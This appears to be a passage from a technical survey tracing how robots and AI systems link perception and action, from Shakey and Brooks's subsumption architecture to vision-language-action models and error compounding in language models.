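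Exponential growth is a worst case here, as T² growth was for Ross and Bagnell. In one experiment, Foster and colleagues used a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, and the shortfall did not increase with the length of the walk.

Rounding actions to a finite list, as the first version of ALVINN did with its 45 directions, makes exact agreement possible, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can itself grow exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the effect of rounding grows only as a power of the task's length if the machine is stable and the policy's probabilities satisfy a smoothness condition.

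### Acting without looking

Many robot policies now use action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and the robot carries them all out before the policy takes a new observation. This is meant to reduce mistakes, even though it briefly turns a closed loop into an open one. The usual explanation is that a robot that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to go wrong.

Chunking helps on the hard task that Simchowitz and colleagues built. Plain copying accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones, did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. But all the learned policies eventually did worse than applying no control at all. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that a more sophisticated learning procedure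 won't be enough, and recommends combining chunking with more varied recordings.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) casts doubt on the usual explanation. It compares chunking with a delayed policy. Like an ordinary policy, the delayed policy makes a new decision at every step, but it bases that decision on what the robot observed some steps earlier. It performed about as well as chunking and had the same theoretical reduction in compounding error, so the benefit seems to come from using older observations rather than from making fewer decisions. A plausible reason is that a policy can't overreact to its latest error before observing it.

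The same delay prevents a robot from reacting when a cup slips. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) examined what happens to an error in a chunked system, both when the robot finishes the chunk and when it stops to choose again. The error clearly died away in few situations, and where the measurements were clear, it often grew. The paper concludes that designers shouldn't expect policies to learn to recover through ordinary imitation, and should train recovery explicitly by exposing policies to disturbances.

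Copying can still be a good choice despite these problems. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that policies trained on human demonstrations have solved tasks that competing reinforcement learning methods could not. It advises designers to look for the causes of failure in data coverage and in differences between training and use before blaming supervised learning itself.

### AlphaGo's two players

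A copied policy can also improve by continuing to learn from the results of its own actions. The best-known early example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui by five games to none. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a network as a classifier to predict a human expert's next move from the board, using 30 million positions from games on an internet server.

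On new positions, the network chose the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. In 100 moves it would choose a different move from the expert about 43 times, and the T² bound gives no useful guarantee at that error rate. But a Go position often has several good moves, so many of those differences do little harm. Even so, small improvements in accuracy made the program much stronger.

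Silver and colleagues then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself. They rewarded or punished every move in a game according to the game's result, which is essentially Widrow's bootstrapping with a far larger network and far more games. The new version won more than 80% of its games against the one that only copied experts. Without looking any moves ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated 100,000 continuations before each move.

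AlphaGo looked ahead, using a policy network to suggest which moves to examine. A network trained to copy human experts did this better than one trained by self-play, even though it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because human experts choose a varied range of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on the single move it rates best. The self-play network was more useful for judging positions, so AlphaGo evaluated the suggested moves partly with another network, trained to predict who would win when the self-play network played itself.

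## How have machines combined seeing and acting, from Shakey to today's robots?

AlphaGo received an exact description of the board before every move, but a robot has to work out what is around it from cameras and other sensors. Its designers must therefore decide where recognition ends and action begins, and what information passes from one to the other. In the early 1970s, the vision programs of the robot Shakey passed on short statements in logic. In many robots of the 2020s, the part that analyzes the scene passes on thousands of numbers that no engineer can interpret.

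### Shakey

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed Shakey between 1966 and 1972. The Computer History Museum calls it the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. Shakey was a cart with a motor for each of its two driving wheels, a television camera, a range-finder, and wire "catwhiskers" that detected bumps. The computers that controlled it were too big to fit on the cart, so they communicated with it by radio.

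Shakey's team decided at the start not to do extensive research on visual pattern recognition. According to the project reports reprinted in Nilsson's *Shakey the Robot* (1984), they thought existing methods would be good enough if the surroundings were simple. They filled the rooms with plain boxes and wedges, chose floor tiles without visible markings, and used overhead lights that left almost no shadows. A dark strip along the foot of each wall marked where the floor ended. The boxes were at first partly black, for contrast, but black reflected too little light for the range-finder. Red paint worked because it looked dark to the camera but reflected enough light for the range-finder.

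The first complete version of Shakey, finished in 1969, used separate programs for recognition, planning and movement. One turned the camera picture into a line drawing and identified the objects in it, a theorem prover worked out a plan, and a third translated the plan directly into movements. As Raphael (1972) explains in *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, the plan ran in an open loop, with nothing checking whether each movement had worked, so a small error anywhere could ruin the rest of it. The robot also had two descriptions of the room, a grid for finding routes and a set of logical statements for planning, and the programmers couldn't keep them consistent.

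Raphael says the team had overlooked both problems because researchers had been studying the major components separately. Testing a vision program on photographs or a planning program on written puzzles doesn't show what happens when a wheel slips halfway through a plan.

### One task from picture to wheels

The second version, finished in 1971, had a single description of the world and checked its progress. Nilsson reprints an account of a task that the team planned in detail, and later carried out and filmed. Shakey starts in one room and receives a typed English command to use Box 2 to block the door between the clock room and the computer room. A language program translates this into a goal:

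BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2)

The three names stand for the door, the clock room and the box. The world model, the robot's stored description of its surroundings, contains 170 statements of this kind. They record the positions of walls, doors and boxes, and which doorways are clear.

A planning program called STRIPS then looks for a sequence of actions that would make the goal true. It knows three things about each action: the conditions that must hold beforehand, the statements that the action makes false, and the statements that it makes true. The predicted result is

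new model = old model − deleted statements + added statements

Going through a door, for example, requires the robot to be next to the door and the doorway to be clear on both sides. The action deletes the statement that the robot is in the old room and adds one that it is in the new room. All other statements stay the same. The theorem prover in the first version had needed separate statements for what an action left unchanged, such as that an open window stays open when the robot moves.

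To block the door, Shakey must be in the clock room. To get there it must go through another door, and so on back to where it is now. STRIPS produces five actions:

1. Go to the door of the "mystery room", the only room whose contents are not in the model.
2. Go through it.
3. Go to the door of the clock room.
4. Go through it.
5. Push Box 2 in front of the computer-room door.

STRIPS saves the plan with blanks in place of the names of the rooms, doors and box, so that it can reuse the plan for other tasks.

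A program called PLANEX carries out the plan. A vision program checks through the doorway that the way ahead is clear, and the first two actions succeed. The experimenters then put a new box in front of the door to the clock room. Before Shakey crosses the mystery room, the vision program checks again and reports an obstacle and its rough position.

Another vision program must then turn a picture into a statement. It points the camera at the obstacle and takes a coarse 60-line picture. It uses the world model to calculate where the wall should meet the floor and erases everything above that line. It divides the rest into regions of similar brightness and identifies the floor using a score that is higher for large, bright regions low in the picture. The regions that touch the floor are candidates for the faces of the box, and the program finds the corners where those faces meet the floor.

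A single picture doesn't normally show how far away a point is. The program gets round this by assuming that the box stands on the floor. Shakey's camera was about 4.1 feet up, so a corner that appears at an angle α below the horizontal is at a distance of roughly

distance = 4.1 / tan α

At 20 degrees this gives 11.3 feet, and at 21 degrees it gives 10.7, so a one-degree error shifts the box's estimated position by about seven inches.

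The program names the obstacle BOX3, adds its position and size to the model, and records that it blocks the door. It also assumes, without evidence, that Shakey could push the box. Shakey does not use the picture again. Its route planner treats every object as a circle, so it ignores even the box's corners.

The third action can no longer succeed, so PLANEX tries other rooms and doors in the blanks of the saved plan and finds a working route through the computer room. It doesn't have to call STRIPS again.

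To go to a door, Shakey must break the trip into movements its motors can make. A route planner divides the trip into straight lines, and Shakey follows each line by turning to face the next point and rolling to it. If the next point is 4 feet ahead and 3 feet to the right, Shakey turns 37 degrees to the right and rolls 5 feet. A radio link carries the direction, speed and distance to the motors.

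| Stage | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Vision program | A picture and the robot's estimated position | The position and size of a box |
| World model | New facts from vision and movement | Statements about rooms, doors and boxes |
| STRIPS | A goal and the statements | A list of actions with their expected effects |
| PLANEX | The list and the latest statements | The next action |
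| Action program | "Go to this door" | Turns and rolls |
| Motor control | "Roll 5 feet" | Steps of the wheel motors |

### Feedback inside the pipeline

The second Shakey had feedback at several levels, although the table suggests a one-way pipeline. After each action, PLANEX searched the plan for the last action that the current model allowed. It could therefore repeat a step that had failed, or skip one that a lucky accident had made unnecessary. The box-pushing program similarly kept checking whether the box had arrived, hit a wall or slipped away from the bar that pushed it. To prevent endless attempts, it normally tried the same correction no more than three times.

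Vision also depended on action. Shakey kept an estimate of the error in its own position, which grew with every movement. When the estimate exceeded a set tolerance, the robot took a picture of a nearby corner or doorpost and corrected its position. These measurements were accurate only to about 5 degrees in angle, a serious error on a long trip because a robot that sets off 5 degrees wrong is 1.7 feet off course after 20 feet.

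The control programs used vision to answer specific questions, such as whether a path was clear or where a certain box was, and never to produce a general description of a scene. This was close to Minsky's earlier standard that distinctions are worth recognising only if a machine can use them. It also made the vision programs faster and more reliable, because they could use what the model already contained. But errors in the model led to errors in recognition. The program that located boxes needed the robot's position relative to the walls to within about a foot, or it could erase the wrong part of the picture.

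Shakey worked slowly even in these simple rooms. According to Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, it could make and carry out a plan over a period of hours on a very good day. Nothing else in the rooms moved unless the experimenters moved it on purpose. Raphael wanted to study changing environments next, and thought perception and problem-solving needed to be much more closely integrated. He argued that interpreting a picture was itself a problem-solving task.

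### Recognition returns to AI

Shakey was part of AI's return to recognition, which Newell dates to 1965, when Lawrence Roberts published a program that recognised solid objects with flat faces. The program described a scene part by part, as Minsky had recommended. It also started from a model of what the scene could contain, so recognition became a kind of reasoning. Both features suited researchers who already wrote programs to manipulate symbols.

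This did not reunite the two communities. Newell recalls little controversy or contact between them. Robotics then separated from AI for most of the 1970s. Industrial robots developed as a branch of engineering, and their designers kept the need for sensing to a minimum. A robot hardly needs a camera if the same part is always in the same place. Robotics rejoined AI around 1980, partly because Americans were worried about industrial competition from Japan and West Germany. This revived an old question about whether AI students needed to learn mechanics.

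### Brooks's layers

By the mid-1980s, most AI researchers thought a mobile robot should have a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system, as Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. The sensing system built a model of the world, the planner used the model to choose actions, and the execution system carried them out. Such a robot can act only as fast as the whole chain. If it takes ten seconds to update its model and make a new plan, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second will have moved 14 metres.

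Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed a different way to divide a robot's control system in *A robust layered control system for a mobile robot* (1986). He built it from layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and the third makes it explore. Brooks listed eight levels in all, and the higher ones include building maps, noticing changes, planning, and reasoning about how objects behave. The layers run at the same time, and a higher layer can replace the output of a lower one. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture.

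The first two layers need little description, as a simplified version shows. The robot has a ring of sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing echoes. The lowest layer treats each echo as a push away from whatever caused it, with a strength of 1/d² at a distance of d metres. If one object is 2 metres ahead and another is 1 metre to the left, the pushes are 0.25 backwards and 1 to the right, so the robot moves right and slightly backwards.

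The wandering layer picks a new direction every few seconds. If it picks straight ahead with a strength of 1, adding the pushes leaves 0.75 forwards and 1 to the right. This combined command replaces the one from the lowest layer, and the robot heads about 53 degrees to the right of straight ahead. If the wandering layer stops working, the lowest layer regains control and the robot still avoids obstacles.

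The robot never decides whether the thing on its left is a chair or a person. It follows a rule like "if shiny then pick up". A designer can also test each layer on a real robot before adding the next, which would have exposed the problems that SRI discovered only when it combined its separately developed programs. Brooks reported that his system had controlled a robot as it wandered around laboratories and computer rooms that nobody had specially prepared.

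In his 1991 essay "Intelligence without representation", Brooks argued more broadly that a robot should consult the world through its sensors rather than consult a stored model of it. One of his examples was Herbert, a robot that his student Jonathan Connell built to collect drink cans. Each of Herbert's actions changed the world in a way that triggered the next. When Herbert reached a can, the arm started to move because it sensed that the wheels had stopped, not because the part that drove the wheels sent it a message. The hand closed when something interrupted a beam of light between its fingers.

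Shakey already had a few such links. Its motors stopped if a catwhisker touched something, without any input from the world model, and a higher-level program could override this reflex when the robot needed to push a box. Brooks's objection therefore applies much more strongly to the open-loop robot of 1969 than to its successor. But Shakey still followed a central plan, with reflexes as a safety measure, whereas Brooks wanted to build the whole robot out of reflexes.

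### Where the layers stopped

Herbert's method works only when the robot can sense a signal for each next step. It would not have worked for Shakey's detour, because nothing about the door to the computer room, seen from the mystery room, showed that it led to the clock room. Only a stored map could connect the two. The philosopher David Kirsh made this objection to Brooks in 1991 in "Today the earwig, tomorrow man?" He accepted that a great deal of behaviour needs no concepts, but argued that tasks such as planning ahead and reasoning about absent things require them.

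Adding layers is also difficult, because each new layer has to override the lower ones at the right moments. Its designer needs to know how the lower layers behave in every situation where the new one might intervene. With n layers, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could conflict, which is 3 pairs for three layers and 28 for all eight of Brooks's levels.

Moore (2016), in *PCT and Beyond*, repeats the common criticism that Brooks's approach was hard to extend to more complex robots. He also thinks Brooks rejected internal models partly to make a point, since Brooks's own list of levels includes building maps. The approach did very well on tasks that suited it, such as vacuuming. iRobot, which Brooks helped found in 1990, had sold more than 10 million Roomba vacuum cleaners by the time Moore wrote. A robot can clean most of a floor without a plan, as long as it keeps moving and doesn't get stuck.

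Many later robots combined the two approaches in three layers. Fast control loops handled movement, a middle layer decided which loops to run, and a slow planner worked in the background. The layers differed in speed and in how much data they had to store. Engineers still had to decide by hand what information each layer should pass to the next.

### Letting training decide

Neural networks offered a way to avoid that decision. ALVINN had already turned road images into steering directions without listing objects in between, but it learned from a driver's actions. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score.

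Its input was the last four screen images, reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. It needed several because, as with the pole on the cart, one picture doesn't show speed. Its output was one number for each joystick action, Q(x, a), which predicted the future reward from taking action a in situation x. The program usually chose the action with the highest number. Training moved each prediction towards

r + γ · (the highest Q(x′, a′) over all actions a′)

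where r is the reward just received and x′ is the next situation. This is the temporal-difference method again, but the network also had to learn what to look for on the screen.

Two techniques made the training more like that of a classifier. The program stored its last million experiences and trained on random samples from them, so successive examples were no longer nearly identical. It also calculated the targets, which served as labels, with an older copy of the network, so they stayed fixed until that copy was replaced, which happened only occasionally. With the same design and settings for all 49 games, the network reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29. It scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to complete a long series of actions before the first reward. It also needed about 38 days of play for each game, far more than most robots can practise.

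In 2016, Sergey Levine, Chelsea Finn and colleagues at Berkeley published a more efficient method for a real robot arm in "End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies". During training, the robot held the target object in its other hand, which gave the computer the object's exact position and made it fairly easy to find good movements for each position. A network then learned to reproduce those movements from the camera picture and the arm's joint measurements, without receiving the object's position. It output the turning forces for the motors.

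They compared this network with two whose vision part was trained separately. In one, the vision part learned to estimate the object's position and passed only that estimate to the controller. In the other, it learned the same task but passed on 32 points in the picture that it had learned to use. In both, the vision part stayed fixed while the controller learned.

| Task, in positions used for training | Trained together | Separate, passing 32 points | Separate, passing the estimated position |
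|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging a coat hanger | 100% | 89% | 56% |
| Putting a block in a shape-sorting cube | 96% | 70% | 0% |
| Fitting a toy hammer under a nail | 91% | 62% | 9% |

Each success rate comes from between 18 and 45 attempts, so small differences mean little, but most of these differences are large. The rates also show that the loss depended on what the vision part passed to the controller. The estimated position wasn't accurate enough for fitting a block through a hole, though the best estimate would have been enough under the conditions of the separation principle. The 32 points kept more of the information in the picture, which the controller could use to correct the errors.

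Each jointly trained network could do only the task it had trained on, in scenes much like those in its training data, and it learned nothing general about objects such as hammers.

### Movements written as words

Vision-language models train on pictures and text from the web, learn about a huge variety of objects, and can answer questions about an image. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements. Google DeepMind introduced the term in 2023 with RT-2, which adapted vision-language models with up to 55 billion parameters.

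A language model writes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. At each step it assigns a probability to every token on the list, so it acts as a classifier with many thousands of categories. RT-2 controlled a robot by representing movements as tokens. The range of each movement was divided into 256 equal bins, and each bin had its own token. An instruction to the arm consisted of eight tokens: three for moving the hand, three for turning it, one for the gripper, and one for whether the task was finished.

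The same method for a single arm joint looks like this. Suppose an elbow can take any angle from −90 to +90 degrees. Each bin is 180/256, or about 0.7 degrees wide. To write an angle of 20 degrees, the computer calculates

(20 + 90) / 180 × 256 = 156.4

and drops the fraction, which gives bin 156. To move the arm, it converts the bin back into the angle at its centre, 20.04 degrees. The error here is tiny, but it can be as large as 0.35 degrees. If the hand is 60 centimetres from the elbow, that puts it almost 4 millimetres off. Bins that represent small changes of position work better. If the elbow can turn by at most 5 degrees in either direction per step, each bin is only 0.04 degrees wide and the largest error at the hand is about 0.2 millimetres. RT-2 used changes of this sort, though for the position of the hand instead of the angles of the joints.

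The network outputs the numbers one after another, so it has to choose among only 256 bins at a time. Choosing all seven movements at once, with 256 bins each, would mean choosing among about 7 × 10¹⁶ combinations.

Bins also let the network represent a choice between different actions. If half the people who recorded demonstrations went round a cup on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimise squared error tends to output the average and knock the cup over. A classifier can give high probabilities to both sides and then pick one. However, ordinary classification scores a near miss no better than a large error, which is the problem that led Pomerleau to train ALVINN towards a hill of values.

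RT-2 was trained on web pictures and text alongside robot recordings so that it would keep what it already knew. It could use that knowledge to follow some instructions, such as picking up the extinct animal from a group of toys that included a dinosaur. On objects, backgrounds and rooms that were not in the robot recordings, it succeeded about 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor. But it didn't learn any new movements from the web, and it could pick up the toy dinosaur only because the robot recordings included many examples of picking things up.

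RT-2 produces both words and movements with the same network, and even the same final layer, so it is hard to say where recognition ends. It chooses each token by classification, and its training is imitation learning with a label for every token. In use, however, RT-2 is a controller, and its mistakes can compound like those of any policy learned by imitation.

### Movements drawn from noise

Choosing tokens one at a time is slow. The largest version of RT-2 could make only one to three decisions per second. At that rate, a hand moving at half a metre per second travels at least 17 centimetres between decisions. Delicate work such as folding clothes requires many more movements per second, often from two arms at once. If each arm movement takes seven tokens, 50 movements in one second take 350 tokens per arm.

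In October 2024, the company Physical Intelligence released π0, which adds a network of about 300 million adjustable numbers to a vision-language model of about 3 billion. The smaller network, called the action expert, generates 50 movements at once, as continuous values rather than bins. It uses flow matching, a method related to the diffusion that other robot policies use.

For one joint and one moment, the method works as follows. Suppose the demonstrated angle is 20 degrees, and the computer draws a random starting value of −4. A straight path from one to the other is

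value at time τ = (1 − τ) × (−4) + τ × 20

where τ runs from 0 to 1. The value has to rise by 24 over the whole path. In training, the network receives a point somewhere along the path, along with the picture and the instruction, and learns to output the direction, +24. In use, there is no demonstrated angle. The computer draws a random value, asks the network for a direction, takes a small step, and asks again. With ten steps and a perfect prediction, it would go from −4 to −1.6, then 0.8, and so on to 20.

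Each step adjusts all 50 movements at once, so ten steps replace hundreds of tokens. Different random starting values can also lead to different actions, so the robot can go round the cup on either side.

Tokens have remained useful in training. Simple bins work badly for fast movements because each token is nearly always the same as the one before, so a network can score well just by repeating it. In January 2025, Karl Pertsch and colleagues published FAST, which compresses a whole sequence of movements into a few tokens, much as JPEG compresses a picture. Training a model of π0's kind with these tokens took as little as a fifth of the computing, but the finished model produced movements several times more slowly.

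### Slow interpreters and fast movers

A vision-language model takes time to process a picture, even if it doesn't have to write out every movement. Several 2025 designs therefore ran it less often than the network that moves the robot.

| Design | The slow part | The fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Helix (Figure, February 2025) | Updates 7 to 9 times a second | Controls the upper body 200 times a second |
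| GR00T N1 (Nvidia, March 2025) | Updates about 10 times a second | Outputs 120 movements a second |
| Gemini Robotics (Google DeepMind, March 2025) | Answers from a data centre in under 160 milliseconds | Runs on the robot and outputs 50 movements a second |

In Figure's Helix, a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers condenses what matters in the scene and the instruction into a list of numbers, 8 times a second. A faster network with 80 million adjustable numbers chooses the robot's movements using the latest list, new camera pictures and the positions of the joints. It makes about 25 movement decisions per list, and the list is always a little out of date. Figure reproduced this delay during training so that the faster network would learn to cope with it.

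This design resembles the three-layer robots of the 1990s, but training now determines what one layer passes to another. Helix's designers trained both parts together, so the fast network's errors could change what the slow network sends. The list that Helix passes on has no agreed meaning, whereas the slow part of Shakey could pass on "BOX3 blocks the door", which a programmer could read and correct.

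Some of the rates in the table measure how often a robot outputs movements, not how quickly it can react. GR00T N1 outputs 120 movements a second, but it generates them in groups of 16, which last about 0.13 seconds, and doesn't use a new picture for each movement. Gemini Robotics outputs 50 movements a second, but it needs about a quarter of a second to go from a new picture to a new group of movements. If a cup starts to slip just after the camera takes its picture, it will keep slipping for at least that long before the robot can respond.

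Later designs have added levels above and below the existing ones. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, uses a separate reasoning model to break a task into steps, which it passes to the movement model in ordinary language. People can again read what passes between the levels, as they could with the list of actions that STRIPS passed to PLANEX, though nothing checks these steps against formal conditions. In January 2026, Figure announced Helix 02, which added a third network below the other two. It runs 1,000 times a second and handles balance and coordination, so the network above it can control the whole body while the robot walks. Most of the evidence for how well these systems work comes from the companies' own tests and demonstrations.

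### Protecting what the interpreter knows

Levine's results suggest that designers should train recognition and action together. This is more complicated in large vision-language-action models, because the recognition part starts with knowledge from the web that robot recordings could never replace. When an untrained action expert makes large early errors, backpropagation carries the corrections into the vision-language model, where they can damage that knowledge.

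In "Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models" (2025), Danny Driess and colleagues at Physical Intelligence stopped corrections for the action expert's errors from changing the vision-language model. The action expert could still use that model's internal numbers.

Blocking alone would leave the vision-language model with no training signal about robots. Driess and colleagues therefore also trained it to predict the robot's movements as compressed tokens, while continuing to train it on web pictures and questions. The model learned about movement by classification, and the action expert learned to generate continuous movements. In use, the robot needed only the action expert's output, so it didn't have to wait for the tokens.

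This combination trained much faster than the original π0 and followed instructions better. Driess and colleagues also tried simply freezing the vision-language model completely, but that failed. A model trained only on web pictures can name a cup, but it may not represent exactly where the handle is relative to a gripper, which web captions rarely mention.

Nvidia nevertheless froze the vision-language part in GR00T N1.5, released in mid-2025, and reported that the robot followed instructions much better than it had with the previous version. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because Nvidia had started from a vision-language model that was better at locating objects in pictures and had changed several other things at the same time. Freezing may therefore work if the model has already learned the distinctions the controller needs. In that case, the web training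 and the robot training can be done one after the other.

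## Is a language model a classifier or a controller?

RT-2 chose arm movements the same way it chose words, by picking tokens from a list. A language model without a robot is also hard to label as either a classifier or a controller. It is a classifier during pretraining, but when it writes, its outputs become its inputs, and when it has tools, its outputs also change files and websites. Experiments can test whether the model behaves differently in these roles.

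### Pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The categories are all the tokens in its vocabulary. The network reads the text so far and calculates a score sᵢ for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (the sum of e^(sⱼ) over the whole vocabulary)

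Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "cup", "pot" and "sink", and the text so far is "She poured the tea into the". Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is whatever the author wrote next, and the loss is

cross-entropy = −log(the probability given to the label)

This is 0.41 if the author wrote "cup" and 2.41 if she wrote "sink". To reduce it, training pushes each score in the direction

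−(pᵢ − yᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 for the label and 0 for every other word. If the label is "cup", its score gets a push of +0.33, while "pot" gets −0.24 and "sink" −0.09. This is the Adaline's error correction again, with a probability in place of the weighted sum.

Many sentences have no single right ending. If writers end a sentence with "cup" 70% of the time, "pot" 20% and "sink" 10%, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Pretraining therefore favours matching these frequencies over putting all the probability on the most likely word.

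The model's answers don't affect the training text, so the loop is open. Even if the model gives "sink" the highest probability, the next example still begins "She poured the tea into the cup". A person also supplied the label, and it arrives with each example, so this is classification by all three properties that distinguish it from control.

Training a language model to predict human text is also imitation learning, with the people who wrote the text as the experts. The training loss, cross-entropy, is the logarithmic loss that Foster and colleagues recommended. Their guarantee doesn't apply here, though, because it assumes an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, and people finish the same sentence in different ways.

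### Writing

To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. If the program picks "sink", the model has to continue a story in which someone has thrown her tea away. This is a closed loop, but a small one because nothing outside the text changes.

The model trained on text written by people but has to continue its own text, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) treated writing as imitation learning and measured the effect in models of the time. The percentage of extra errors grew almost in proportion to the length of the text, so the total grew roughly with the square of the length, as in Ross and Bagnell's worst case. When the program always picked the most probable token, the model made over 70% more errors than it would have without exposure bias.

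### Reinforcement learning and tools

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer y to a prompt x and receives a reward r(x, y). The reward may come from a program that checks a calculation or runs some code, or from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Designers typically look for the policy π that maximises

the average of r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

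Here π₀ is the model as it was before this stage, and β is a positive constant. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model and is zero on average if nothing has changed. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and a correct answer earns 1 point. The best policy then answers correctly about 40% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and over 99.9% with β = 0.1. Lowering β moves the model further from human text and toward answers that earn more reward.

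*Rate or Fate?* (2026) suggests treating the whole answer as one action, because the reward arrives only when the answer is finished. On that view, training on single answers is barely control, since the next prompt comes from the same list whatever the model wrote. The model's output affects its later input only within an answer, where each token becomes part of the input for the next.

Tools extend the feedback loop beyond the model's own text. A program sends some of the model's outputs to other software as search queries or commands, then adds the results to the text. The model can correct a wrong number in its next sentence, but it can't restore a deleted file just by acknowledging the mistake. The text also no longer contains the whole state, because a file or website can change without the text showing it.

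| Stage | Feedback | When it arrives | Do outputs change later inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The token that the author wrote | With each token | No |
| Writing | None | Never | Yes, within the text |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | A score for the answer | After the whole answer | Within an answer, but not from one prompt to the next |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | A score for the result | After many tool calls | Yes, including files and websites |

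### Do errors multiply?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in a 2023 debate that models which write one token at a time are doomed. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) restates his argument using a 1% chance of error per token. The chance that a 100-token text has no errors is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 tokens, it is about 1 in 23,000.

The same arithmetic can support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps H a model can complete with probability s if each step succeeds with probability p:

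H ≈ log s / log p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task without error, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance at 693 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete with the same chance of success, so an improvement too small to notice on a short test can greatly improve results on a long task.

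Both calculations assume that every step is equally likely to go wrong and that one error ruins the whole result. *Beyond Exponential Decay* objects that only a small share of the tokens in a long text carry its meaning. If nine of the 100 tokens mattered, the chance of getting them all right would be 91%. There may also be many acceptable answers. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still expects errors to compound, but it counts an output as a success if it is close enough to the reference. For code, closeness can be measured by the number of failed tests.

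The other reply to LeCun is that a model can repair its errors. A token stays in the text once the program has added it, but later tokens can correct it, as when a model writes "wait, that should be 12". *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) says instead that a model can't roll back an early error, and proposes training models to erase parts of their reasoning.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) measured how often a language model recovers from an error in its reasoning. It took correct step-by-step answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in another 45%. The other 28% of continuations went wrong, although a simpler method of sorting the results gave 43%. If 28% of errors lead to failure, a model with a 1% error rate per step has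 a 76% chance of completing 100 steps successfully, about twice LeCun's figure.

An error that an experimenter inserts may be easier to spot than one the model makes itself. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that models reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably improve it, and sometimes make it worse. The survey also reports a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-review is especially bad at correcting.

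### Learning from one's own mistakes, in the wrong direction

Sinha and colleagues tested whether every step is equally likely to go wrong. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning and no recall from training. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its last total, even if that total was already wrong.

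All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, so its error rate must have risen as the runs went on.

A long text can itself confuse a model, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but they also became less accurate when the history contained errors.

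It is reasonable for a next-token classifier to continue a transcript full of wrong sums with another wrong sum. Such a transcript is more likely than a clean one to continue that way, and a better predictor will pick up the pattern. The same behavior makes errors compound when the model is used as a controller.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern and more likely to get the task right. Or accuracy may have held because the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns and the models worked out each new answer without referring to the old ones.

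Other remedies did less well. Telling models to check their previous total helped some of them at first, but the checks used up the space available for text, and reasoning models made mistakes in the checks. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. This is possible here because the running total is the state in Powell's sense, so the model doesn't need the earlier turns.

Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add up the numbers for more than six words at once without it. With reasoning, GPT-5 could do this for 2,176 words and Claude 4 Sonnet for 432, with at least 80% accuracy. These are 2025 models, and newer ones have replaced them.

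Later work has both narrowed and widened the finding. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same family of models but asked them to write a counter that only went up by one each time, and the counter stayed correct where the running sum had failed. The failure apparently occurs only when the individual steps are hard enough to get wrong.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong solutions into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier answer. Performance fell by 38% on spatial maths problems and 40% on programming problems. The models tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro with room to reason before answering, so reasoning probably doesn't give complete protection. The test was harsher than the running total in one respect, because the wrong answer in the text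 was for the same question the model now faced, and the model could simply repeat it.

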